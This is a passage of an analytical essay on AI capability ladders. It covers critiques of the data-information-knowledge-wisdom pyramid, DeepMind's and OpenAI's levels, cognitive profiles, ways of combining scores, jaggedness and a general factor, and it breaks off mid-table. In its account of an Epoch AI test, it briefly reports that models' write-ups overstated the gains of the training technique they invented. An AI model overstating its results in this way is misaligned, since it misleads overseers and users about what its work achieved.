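Turning the pyramid upside down does not quite fix it, though, because neither data nor knowledge can be the bottom layer. The theory behind the voltmeter drew partly on earlier measurements, so data and knowledge each help to produce the other, as Frické also concludes.

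Some know-how is hard to see as a refined form of recorded information. A child learning to ride a bicycle may not need any particular piece of information. A coach can help an experienced rider by telling her to keep her weight on the outside pedal in a corner, but neither of them could write down most of what she knows. Ackoff's account does fit other skills, such as solving a quadratic equation, that people can write down as a list of instructions. Frické suggests that managers who want instructions should define knowledge as facts and rules, which they can record, and leave out skills like the cyclist's.

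Wisdom fits the pyramid even less well. A wise person uses facts and skills but also needs to know which goals are worth pursuing and what to sacrifice for them, and then has to act on this. Frické concludes that wisdom belongs to a different category and cannot be derived from the lower layers. In *The great chain of knowledge*, Weinberger (2000) argues that if wisdom were the next step after knowledge, colleges would be full of wise people. He thinks experience is a more likely source of wisdom, and he can imagine someone being wise without much data or information.

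In his 2010 article, Weinberger objects to the idea that knowledge results from finer and finer filtering. People gain knowledge by being curious, making mistakes and talking to each other. They also need some knowledge before they can filter anything, because someone has to decide which information is relevant. He suspects the pyramid caught on because companies had spent a great deal on computers and wanted a word for what they were getting in return. That may well explain its popularity, but it doesn't affect whether the pyramid is right.

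### One word, several meanings

Chaim Zins surveyed 45 leading researchers and found at least five different models in their definitions of data, information and knowledge. The models differed in whether they placed the three inside the mind, outside it, or both. This is better evidence of disagreement than the number critics favor, the 130 definitions Zins published, because 45 people who each define three terms produce 135 definitions even if they agree about everything.

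The textbooks that Baškarada and Koronios quote also differ in ways that would change a forecast. One describes knowledge as data or information that someone has organized and processed to convey understanding and experience. Another calls data a property of things and knowledge a property of people. A well-organized database contains knowledge under the first definition but not under the second. Two people in 1990 could therefore have agreed on every fact about computers and still given different answers when asked when computers would have knowledge, one saying "now" and the other "never".

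The pyramid has one name, "knowledge", for several targets, so it hides the kind of misunderstanding that DeepMind's separately named levels can reveal.

### Reasons to keep the pyramid

Jennex, a writer on knowledge management, replied to such criticism in 2009. As Frické reports the argument, the pyramid describes how organizations manage what they know, not reality. Companies want the knowledge their staff need for particular tasks rather than knowledge in general, and the pyramid shows how they might organize the work of getting it.

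This answers the objection about rattlesnakes, since a company can sort its files into layers without believing that one layer logically implies the next. But it also makes the pyramid useless for forecasting, because a description of office procedure implies nothing about what machines will be able to do, or in what order. Jennex and Bartczak later suggested that the layers grow larger toward the top, with data the smallest and wisdom the largest, which is the reverse of the usual pyramid. Nobody should read much into the pyramid's shape when its defenders disagree about which end is wider.

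Baškarada and Koronios argue on more practical grounds that abandoning the hierarchy "does not seem feasible", because most of the literature on information systems relies on its terms. They think researchers should define the terms properly instead. In their version, data are physical signs, which have no meaning because they exist outside any human mind, and information emerges when someone interprets them. The literature's reliance on the terms is a good reason to keep the words but a weaker reason to keep the ranking, because people can use all four words without placing them one above another.

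Bernstein reasoned that if the pyramid captures something real about knowledge, the opposites of its layers might also form a sequence, running from missing data through misinformation and ignorance to folly. He found that they do not, since people make mistakes with accurate data, and those who spread disinformation often understand the truth very well. He denies that the pyramid accurately shows how knowledge develops and would reappraise it, though not necessarily discard it. He still values it as a teaching aid and as a way to trace a wise decision back to the facts behind it.

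Frické believes the pyramid does harm, though none of the above settles this. He argues that it encourages organizations to gather data before they have a question, in the hope that the data will one day turn into information. He cites the philosopher Karl Popper's story of a man who spent his life writing down everything he observed and left the notes to the Royal Society, where they were of no use to science. *Models metaphors and symbols for information and knowledge systems* also warns that basing a knowledge management system on the pyramid may lead to poor design.

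Critics of ladders need claims of real harm like these, but confirming them would require comparing organizations that planned their systems around the pyramid with similar ones that did not. Frické argues from scientific method instead. Language models also complicate his example. Developers trained them on huge amounts of text that people had mostly written for other purposes, and the models can now answer questions that nobody had in mind when the text was collected. In this case, collecting data before knowing the questions worked very well. Tuomi could reply that the text was never raw data, because people who already knew things had written it.

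### Which objections apply to AI ladders?

Several writers, including Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, have placed AI on the pyramid itself. O'Reilly's *The wisdom hierarchy* also does so, describing classification programs as generators of new information and much of the excitement about AI as concerned with information and models of knowledge. DeepMind's and OpenAI's ladders rank AI systems, not the contents of a mind or a database, and this difference determines which objections to the pyramid apply to them.

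Frické's logical objection does not apply to DeepMind's ladder. An Expert system outperforms a Competent one on the same tasks, but DeepMind's researchers never claimed that anyone could produce Expert performance by refining Competent performance. They could therefore accept everything Frické says about rattlesnakes without changing their scheme. Tuomi's reversal does not apply either, because no system can reach the 99th percentile before the 90th.

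These criticisms apply more strongly to OpenAI's steps, especially the point about know-how. The step from reasoners to agents resembles the step from information to know-how, because a reasoner works out an answer and an agent has to act. Someone can know every rule of the road and still drive badly. If acting is partly a skill like driving, better reasoning alone might not produce good agents, and developers would also have to let their models practise. OpenAI's order could still be right, but progress at the second level, reasoners, would be a weaker basis for predicting when the third, agents, will arrive.

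The pyramid and OpenAI's ladder also mix categories. Data are records, know-how is an ability, and wisdom is largely a matter of conduct. OpenAI's list begins with chatbots, a kind of program, and ends with organizations, a kind of institution. DeepMind's performance levels are more uniform, but their comparison group changes from unskilled people at the Emerging level to skilled adults at the Competent level.

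A vague top layer is a serious problem for the pyramid, as Ackoff's forecast shows, but a smaller one for DeepMind's levels. "Better than all humans" is a demanding standard, but it can be tested clearly on a single task such as chess, where the machine can play the world champion. OpenAI's "organizations" is less clear than that but clearer than "wisdom". People know what an organization is, but they would probably disagree about how much of one an AI has to run to qualify.

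Writers have also freely added and removed layers of the pyramid. Ackoff included understanding, but most of his successors dropped it. Zeleny put enlightenment above wisdom. Anthony Debons and colleagues added events, symbols and rules below data. Others have proposed removing wisdom, or replacing the scheme with data, information, messages, learning and advanced knowledge. If people can add or remove layers without discovering anything new about the world, it is doubtful that the layers describe real stages.

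The ladder of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence is now undergoing something similar. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes a "missing stage" between the first two. A system reaches this stage to the extent that it performs competitively on a wide range of tasks without people having to set any hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are choices engineers make when building and training a model, such as how many layers it has or how quickly it learns. Kriuk estimates that a typical project rarely involves fewer than fifty of them, and also counts the choice of a prompt template as a hyperparameter.

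Kriuk argues that larger models cover more tasks but depend on people's choices as much as ever. For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters does not turn into a simple decision tree when one would suit the problem better. The proposed ladder adds two missing stages between narrow and general systems. The first is automated systems, which tune some of their own settings but introduce new ones, and the second is adaptive systems. General systems, at the top, also form their own goals.

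This stage is much better defined than wisdom, since people can count hyperparameters. But it ranks systems by how much people have to configure them, while most definitions of general AI concern what a system can do, and a system can advance on one scale but not the other. Kriuk says that no system without hyperparameters exists yet, so the language models that now produce new mathematics have not reached the adaptive stage. A forecaster who treated that stage as a requirement, and so expected little original work from models that had not reached it, would have been wrong, and it would be fair to attribute the error to the ladder.

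Extra stages also mislead anyone who forecasts by counting them. If a forecaster allows ten years for each step, general AI arrives ten years after narrow AI on the familiar ladder and thirty years after it on Kriuk's, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

DeepMind's percentiles mostly prevent this mistake. Adding a level at the 75th percentile would not move the 90th or change any forecast of when a system will reach it. The pyramid's layers are not based on any such quantity. Neither are OpenAI's steps, unless we rank them by how much work people can hand over before checking it.

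Weinberger ended his 2000 column by replacing the ladder with a bush. Knowledge may make one person strategic, another creative and another funny, and none of these is a step above the others. AI systems branch in much the same way. A forecaster can use percentiles to ask about a single branch, such as when an image generator will outperform 90 percent of working illustrators. But to rate a system across all branches, someone first has to decide how much each branch counts, and percentiles do not help with that.

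## The case for dropping a single scale

If AI systems' abilities branch like Weinberger's bush, forecasters could stop trying to place every system on one scale. Some writers go further and say that general AI is not an event whose date anyone should try to predict. Others still want to measure progress toward it, but would replace the single level with a cognitive profile, which gives a separate score for each mental ability.

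### An event with no consequences?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that little will follow when a company announces that it has built general AI. They say the Manhattan Project had good reason to treat the atomic bomb as a milestone, because nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded and it affected the war almost at once. By contrast, they expect people to disagree about whether general AI has arrived, and they don't expect the economy to change suddenly when it does.

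On economic grounds, they expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity, computing and the internet each did. Before a firm can benefit from a new AI system, someone has to build products around it, train the staff, reorganize the work and settle the legal questions. Workers also adapt. When machines make a task cheap, it loses value and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. A system that outperforms people at most of today's valuable work may therefore not do so for long, because what counts as valuable work keeps changing.

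For the same reason, Kapoor and Narayanan think that defining AGI by economic value is a "category error". In their example, society will not let an AI run large experiments on people, so no AI can do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is. A laboratory test cannot show whether a system outperforms people at work, because that depends partly on what people allow it to do. They conclude that anyone who cares about effects can identify general AI only in retrospect.

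DeepMind's definition avoids this problem because it ignores deployment. But Kapoor and Narayanan object that definitions of this kind amount to benchmarks in practice, and that developers can build systems that beat a benchmark without being much use in the real world.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that American factories had electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. They also cite a Danish study that found language models had almost no effect on the economy through early 2024, and a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20 percent faster. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The Danish study and the trial also concern tools that are now well out of date, and a much more capable system might help firms overcome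 the obstacles to using it.

Even if adoption is slow, the arrival date may still be worth knowing. Nothing special happens on the day a country's median age passes 45, but pension planners would like to know roughly when it will. Slow adoption does make the arrival date less useful for predicting AI's effects. Suppose a labor ministry wants to know when AI will transform employment. Its estimate of the arrival date has a standard deviation of 5 years, and its estimate of the delay before widespread use has a standard deviation of 10. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is about 11 years. Learning the exact arrival date would reduce it only to 10, so for this ministry Kapoor and Narayanan are nearly right.

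They are much less right about dangers that do not depend on adoption. If a model can help someone make a pathogen or speed up its developer's research, the danger begins as soon as it has that ability. Sarma and colleagues also draw this distinction. They would tie safety and security measures to what systems can do, and base labor policy on changes that economists can observe.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly answer this by distinguishing capability from power. A system's power depends on what people let it do, so companies and regulators can limit that power at any level of capability. This works better for a company's own deployments than for a model that thousands of strangers can use. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that AI might one day improve itself without limit, although they doubt it, and they want early warning systems in case it does. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture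 this ability, and that either could arrive without the other. So they reject one forecasting target rather than all forecasting, and they think at least one of the abilities grouped under that target is worth watching for.

### One word for several targets

In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner objects to the word itself, describing AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. People who use the term differ on whether it means AI that matches humans or exceeds them, whether it covers all tasks or only cognitive ones, and whether the point is economic value or learning new things as efficiently as people do.

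The term "AGI" has had more than one meaning from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book whose definition also included some self-understanding and self-control. Nobody had to choose between these definitions then, because no machine came close to meeting either.

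Toner explains that the choice of definition matters now because AI's abilities are uneven, so it may meet different definitions of AGI many years apart. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a high school student and then a PhD graduate, it would have met them all at about the same time. She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was still a decade or more away. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd finds that AI has clearly not met a definition that requires employers to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

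Toner would rather people named the milestone they have in mind and said why it matters. Her suggestions include fully automated AI research, which could lead to very rapid progress, and AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause permanent job losses. She also suggests AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and conscious AI. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* adds that specific terms make a theory easier to prove wrong, which forecasters should want.

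Some of these replacements are better targets than others, though. An inspector could find out whether a company still needs people to do its AI research. "As adaptable as humans" would need almost as much defining as AGI does, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

Dropping the word "AGI" would probably remove only part of the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions. But definitions do affect how people act on a forecast. In war games held in 2024, participants gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This supports Toner, because some participants were in effect advising on different events. It also poses a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan,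 because beliefs about timing changed the advice, although they could reply that those beliefs should not have affected it.

Sarma and colleagues also respond to the claim that AGI is not a coherent thing to predict. They accept that no single quantity underlies it and that nobody agrees on how to combine different abilities. But they point out that a definition requiring expert performance at *every* task is coherent however jagged a system's abilities are. The system doesn't meet it until it reaches that level on the last task. A jagged profile does make it hard to judge progress along the way. A system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to general AI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

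They conclude that decision-makers still need to know how fast abilities are improving and how much work AI could automate. Forecasters should say exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities instead of one threshold. This seems right as a defense of forecasting, but they concede most of what the critics wanted. Toner asks for named milestones, and Kapoor and Narayanan want at least one monitored. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly a new ability changes the wider economy, which no definition of AGI will settle.

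### Ten scores instead of one level

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper by DeepMind researchers, proposes a list of abilities to track, dividing intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic eight.

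Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both this paper and "Levels of AGI". The new paper calls the older scheme a first step, so its authors apparently do not see profiles and levels as competing approaches.

To build a profile, testers give a system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers cannot have trained the system on the answers. An independent body checks the tasks and the results. The tasks vary in format because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answers. People then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. They should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms.

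"Levels of AGI" compares systems only with skilled adults. A system at the 50th percentile in the new framework has outperformed half of a broad sample of adults. For specialized work, that is much easier than outperforming half of the specialists, so forecasters cannot treat the same percentile in the two frameworks as equivalent.

The paper describes three possible profiles for a system: below the human median in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten. These profiles have an order, although the paper does not call them levels, because any system with the third profile is also above the median in every faculty. They also avoid the vague "most tasks" of the older scheme. The two higher profiles set a minimum score for every faculty, so whether a system qualifies depends on its weakest one.

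The framework cannot yet show a trend in AI progress, because the profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind was working with academics to build such tests. The framework also leaves out speed and a system's willingness to take risks, and the paper warns that a profile does not replace testing a system in the job it will do.

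Tools cause a further difficulty. The paper recommends testing a system together with its built-in tools, while admitting that this is a bit like saying a calculator makes people more intelligent. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model that can search the web and run code. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program, even though language models play chess badly by themselves. Someone forecasting "superhuman reasoning" has to decide whether that counts.

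### Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles two real models across ten domains. It defines general AI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

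| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Newer models have since overtaken both, but the table still shows what a profile adds. GPT-5's total was more than double GPT-4's, yet it scored no higher on storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers often work around such gaps, for example by putting large amounts of text into the prompt to make up for missing memory. They warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive. DeepMind's protocol might give some credit for the same workarounds,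 because it tests the system with its tools. Two forecasters could therefore watch a model do the same things and disagree about how much its memory still has to improve.

The equal weights are also questionable. Three of the ten domains concern memory, which makes memory worth 30 points and mathematics only 10. DeepMind's list has one faculty for memory and none for mathematics, so an equally weighted average of its faculties could give the same model quite a different total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the score.

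*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticizes earlier efforts, including this one, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* makes the more basic complaint that language models lack something that most people have but nobody can define precisely. Its writer had a model make a change, then asked if the change was a good idea, and the model answered that it definitely wasn't. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. The complaint may be fair, but forecasters can't do much with it until someone defines the missing ability.

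### Adding up the scores

Suppose one system scores 95 in nine faculties and 10 in the tenth, while another scores 80 in all ten. Which system is closer to general AI depends on how we combine the scores.

| Way of combining the scores | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 86.5 | 80 |
| Arithmetic mean, with the weak faculty worth 30 percent | 69.5 | 80 |
| Geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) | about 76 | 80 |
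| Minimum | 10 | 80 |

The uneven system is ahead by the plain average and behind by every other measure. None of these measures is wrong. An employer who can give the weak tasks to a person may care most about the average, while someone who wants to leave the system unsupervised should probably look at the minimum. But anyone who reports a single number makes that choice for the reader, as DeepMind does by using the word "most" in its levels.

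Even the plain average depends on the units we use. If the scores are percentiles, averaging them treats the distance from the 10th to the 20th as equal to the distance from the 85th to the 95th, which it isn't on a bell curve. If we instead converted each percentile to standard deviations, averaged those, and converted back, the uneven system would be at about the 91st percentile rather than at 86.5.

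Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes a similar criticism of the score from Hendrycks and colleagues. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another, although a person with no long-term memory could not compensate by being good at algebra. Fourati uses a family of averages:

*AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)*

Here the *s* terms are the domain scores, and *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, when *p* is −1. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score drops from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5's from 58 percent (Fourati's figure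 for the arithmetic mean) to 24 percent.

This measure also depends on hidden choices. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16 percent. A replacement a hundred times larger, but still tiny, would have given about 25 percent. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55 percent, up from 16.

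Fourati defends the lower figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, the harder of Chollet's puzzle sets, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. This is weak support, because Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026 the best models scored roughly 70 to 85 percent on the same puzzles. Unless those models' weakest abilities improved just as quickly, the match was probably a coincidence.

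The choice of average can make a forecast less accurate as well as less precise. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years apart. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the totals of 27 and 57 expects a score of 100 in early 2029, while one who uses Fourati's 7 and 24 expects it in 2036. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but the comparison is useful because both measures reach 100 only when every domain does. The forecasters agree about the models and what would count as AGI, so at least one of them must be wrong because of how the scores were combined.

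Publishing only the profile does not fully avoid the problem, because each of its ten scores already combines several results. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's domain scores with geometric means, and on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 percent to 19 or 5 percent, depending on the weights. Auditory processing falls from about 60 percent to almost zero.

### Levels built on a profile

People who use a profile of abilities usually have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model. To do that, they must choose a passing score for each ability, and those scores together define a level.

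*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) builds levels in this way. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, use of tools, cooperation and value for money. AAI-3, or "baby AGI", requires at least 0.75 for autonomy, 0.5 for generality and 0.7 for memory, among other things. AAI-4, "full AGI", raises these to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. A system must also show that it can improve itself, so one that matched professionals at every task but never improved itself would not qualify as full AGI.

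In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) states the rule more generally. A system reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family of tasks, and its score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. Chojecki treats the profile of scores across families as primary and a single overall score as optional.

With a threshold of 50 in every family, the even system in the example above passes and the uneven one fails. Raising the uneven system's nine strong scores from 95 to 99 would not change the result. This rule is clearer than "most tasks", and anyone who sees the profile can tell which ability keeps the system from passing.

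The rule also leaves plenty to decide. Chojecki's thresholds are defaults that users may tighten over time, and the scores depend on reference points, such as the performance of a team of experts, that stay fixed only for a limited period. The definition of the bottom level, AAI-0, has also changed. In the November 2025 paper it is fixed automation that runs scripted work almost without interruption, while in the December paper it covers systems that need human oversight at every step.

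Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system will eventually become superintelligent if it improves fast enough. But the theorem assumes this rate of improvement, and a forecaster needs to know whether a real system would reach it.

Requiring a pass in every family makes forecasting harder, because the level is reached only when the slowest family passes. Suppose each of ten families has a 90 percent chance of passing by 2030. If they improve independently, the chance that all ten pass is only about 35 percent. If they improve together, perhaps because they all depend on the same training methods, it could be as high as 90 percent. To predict when the level will be reached, a forecaster therefore needs to know how closely the abilities move together, as well as having a good forecast for each family.

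## Do abilities arrive in the order of the levels?

If abilities arrive in the order of a ladder's levels, no system should have a higher level's abilities while failing at a lower one's. On OpenAI's ladder, which ranks innovators above agents, a counterexample could be a model that proves new theorems but cannot do a week of ordinary office work alone. On DeepMind's ladder, it would be a system with a low overall level that does some work better than 99 percent of skilled adults. DeepMind's researchers expect such systems, so finding one would not refute their scheme, but it would show that forecasters are wrong to treat a system's overall level as a ceiling on what it can do.

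A fair counterexample should show the same system succeeding at a higher level and failing at a lower one, and the failure should come from the system's abilities rather than from how somebody set it up. Many well-known examples of uneven AI don't meet both conditions. If a forecaster claims only that higher abilities usually follow lower ones, it also matters how large and how common the exceptions are.

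### The jagged frontier

The idea of a "jagged technological frontier" goes back to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) summarizes the result: AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. How hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. This is some evidence against the order of levels in capability ladders, since their designers tend to put what people find hard near the top. But the experiment measured people working with AI, so some of the harm may have come from consultants who trusted answers they should have checked. The AI they used is also long out of date.

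In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at DeepMind (2026) propose a "jaggedness index" to measure the unevenness. They take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average, divide by the human standard deviation, and limit the result to between -3 and 3. The index is the standard deviation of these limited scores across tasks, so a model scores zero if it is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task. Their worked example covers two Gemini models and two tasks.

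| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3 percent of people at competition mathematics but the bottom 16 percent at visual puzzles. Its successor was better at both, and the gap between them was smaller, mainly because the puzzle score rose from 41 to 75 percent.

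Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and their scores use different comparison groups, experts for mathematics and a broader group for the puzzles. Compared with ordinary adults, the model would score higher in mathematics and its profile would be more jagged. Because scores are capped, a system 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 10 above them at another has an index of zero. As models improve, more of their scores will hit the cap, and the index will tend to fall whether or not their abilities even out.

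Morris and colleagues treat a level of general AI as a floor, with spikes of higher ability above it. They warn that someone who forecasts only the floor could be surprised by the spikes, and that a very jagged system might transform society long before its floor reaches general AI. They still assume some order, because they think a system probably needs a minimum of memory or planning before even brilliant mathematical ability has much effect on the world. They expect jaggedness to last, but concede that it may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the abilities it lacked.

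### Physics, invention and learning

Evidence from late 2026 shows how large the spikes have become. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravitation. Each has an answer that is hard to guess and can be checked by a program. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighboring specialty would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. Without web search, it still solved 46.

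Astra solved every problem that any other model solved, but this is little evidence of a fixed order, because no model solved the one problem Astra missed. The order is less tidy among the weaker models. With web search, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, solved 27, but DeepSeek solved a problem about the lowest frequencies a system allows that Gemini got wrong. Each model had only one run, so a single reversal like this could be luck.

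The more interesting reversal is that AI may have mastered calculation, the last stage of a physicist's work, before the earlier stages. In those stages, someone has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a definite problem. Chandra and colleagues find that current agents are not good at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. This is the researchers' impression, which they admit they cannot quantify.

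*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not been exposed to. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated these gains. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human technique, so their results are not a fair comparison.

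In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The researchers attributed the failures to the agents' lack of creativity and judgment.

The scores of 98 percent in physics and 15 percent in invention are hard to compare, so together they are weak evidence against the ladder. They come from different models, of which Astra is the newer. The physics score is a share of correct answers, while the invention score is a share of an improvement, measured against a single human technique. The invention score may also soon be out of date, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that matter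 for AI research. In mathematics, AI has already solved famous open problems. Whether AI has reached OpenAI's fourth level, innovators, therefore depends on the field, which makes it hard to give the level a single date.

Some failures come from the test setup rather than a missing ability. Chandra and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web search but gave no valid answer when it could search the web, because it kept hitting its output length limit.

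Learning from experience is a better counterexample. *Levels of AGI* treats the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether AI systems get better at a hard task by attempting it, using a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. The systems struggled to improve. Epoch AI wanted a fairly obscure game that models would not know from their training, and one where nothing obvious would stop them from improving. Most people improve at a board game after a few attempts. If the models that do research-level physics still cannot, they have reached the upper part of the ladder without an ability that its designers placed near the bottom.

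### Does a higher ability need the lower ones?

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers an explanation for these reversals: a model's strengths and weaknesses reflect which abilities its training data captures. The data mostly records what people produced, such as text and images, and much less of the thinking behind it. Physicists publish their calculations, for example, but seldom write down why they gave up on a problem. On this account, abilities arrive in the order in which the data or some later training supplies them, so a ladder based on human difficulty would match that order only by chance.

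Even so, some abilities must depend on others, and a ladder could be built on those dependencies. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested on a very small scale whether a network that learns a higher skill also learns the lower one. The networks saw boards with numbers in five slots. The lower skill was adding up the numbers in each slot. The higher skill was predicting the kind of board that came next, which depended on the total in slot 1 and on the earlier boards.

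Tsiokos trained the networks only to predict, then used a simple classifier to look for the five totals in their internal states. The classifier identified the total for slot 1 correctly 97 to 98 percent of the time, but the totals for the other slots only 5 to 10 percent of the time. The networks had acquired the part of the lower skill that prediction required and little of the rest. Their predictions were almost perfect on average, but their probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points on specially constructed sequences of boards.

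These networks are tiny, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. But the experiment suggests that while a real prerequisite has to come first, at least in some form, a level usually contains much more than the prerequisites for the next one. For example, a system needs algebra to prove a theorem, but not the memory of past meetings that an office assistant needs all the time.

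An AI can also improve steadily without finishing one level before it starts the next. Gans proposes a model in which an AI is like a bridge whose planks sag more over longer gaps between the supports. If half the gaps are 2 meters long and half are 8, the average gap is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk over the long ones. Doubling the number of supports shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 meters, but the share of the walk over the long ones is still 80 percent. If AI is like this, it gets better everywhere while its weak spots stay weak relative to the rest.

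### The general factor

The best evidence on the other side is that AI systems' scores on different tests correlate. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and science too. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and explained it by a general factor of intelligence, known as *g*. If AI has such a factor, forecasters can infer a good deal about untested abilities from test results on others.

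Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for the factor in the scores of language models. The method, principal component analysis, works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Convert each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that test's average, so that every test has a variance of 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the converted scores that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is the general factor.
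4. Divide the variance of the sum by the number of tests, to get the share of all the variation that the factor explains.

If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is *(1 + (K − 1)r) / K*. With five tests, it would be 20 percent if the scores were uncorrelated and 100 percent if they were perfectly correlated.

Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The factor explained 90 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical studies of people.

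Much of that agreement comes from the passage of time. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Similarly, newer models are better than older ones at everything. To correct for this, Krakauer removed the time trend and also compared only models from the same period.

| Models | Number | Share explained by the factor |
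|---|---|---|
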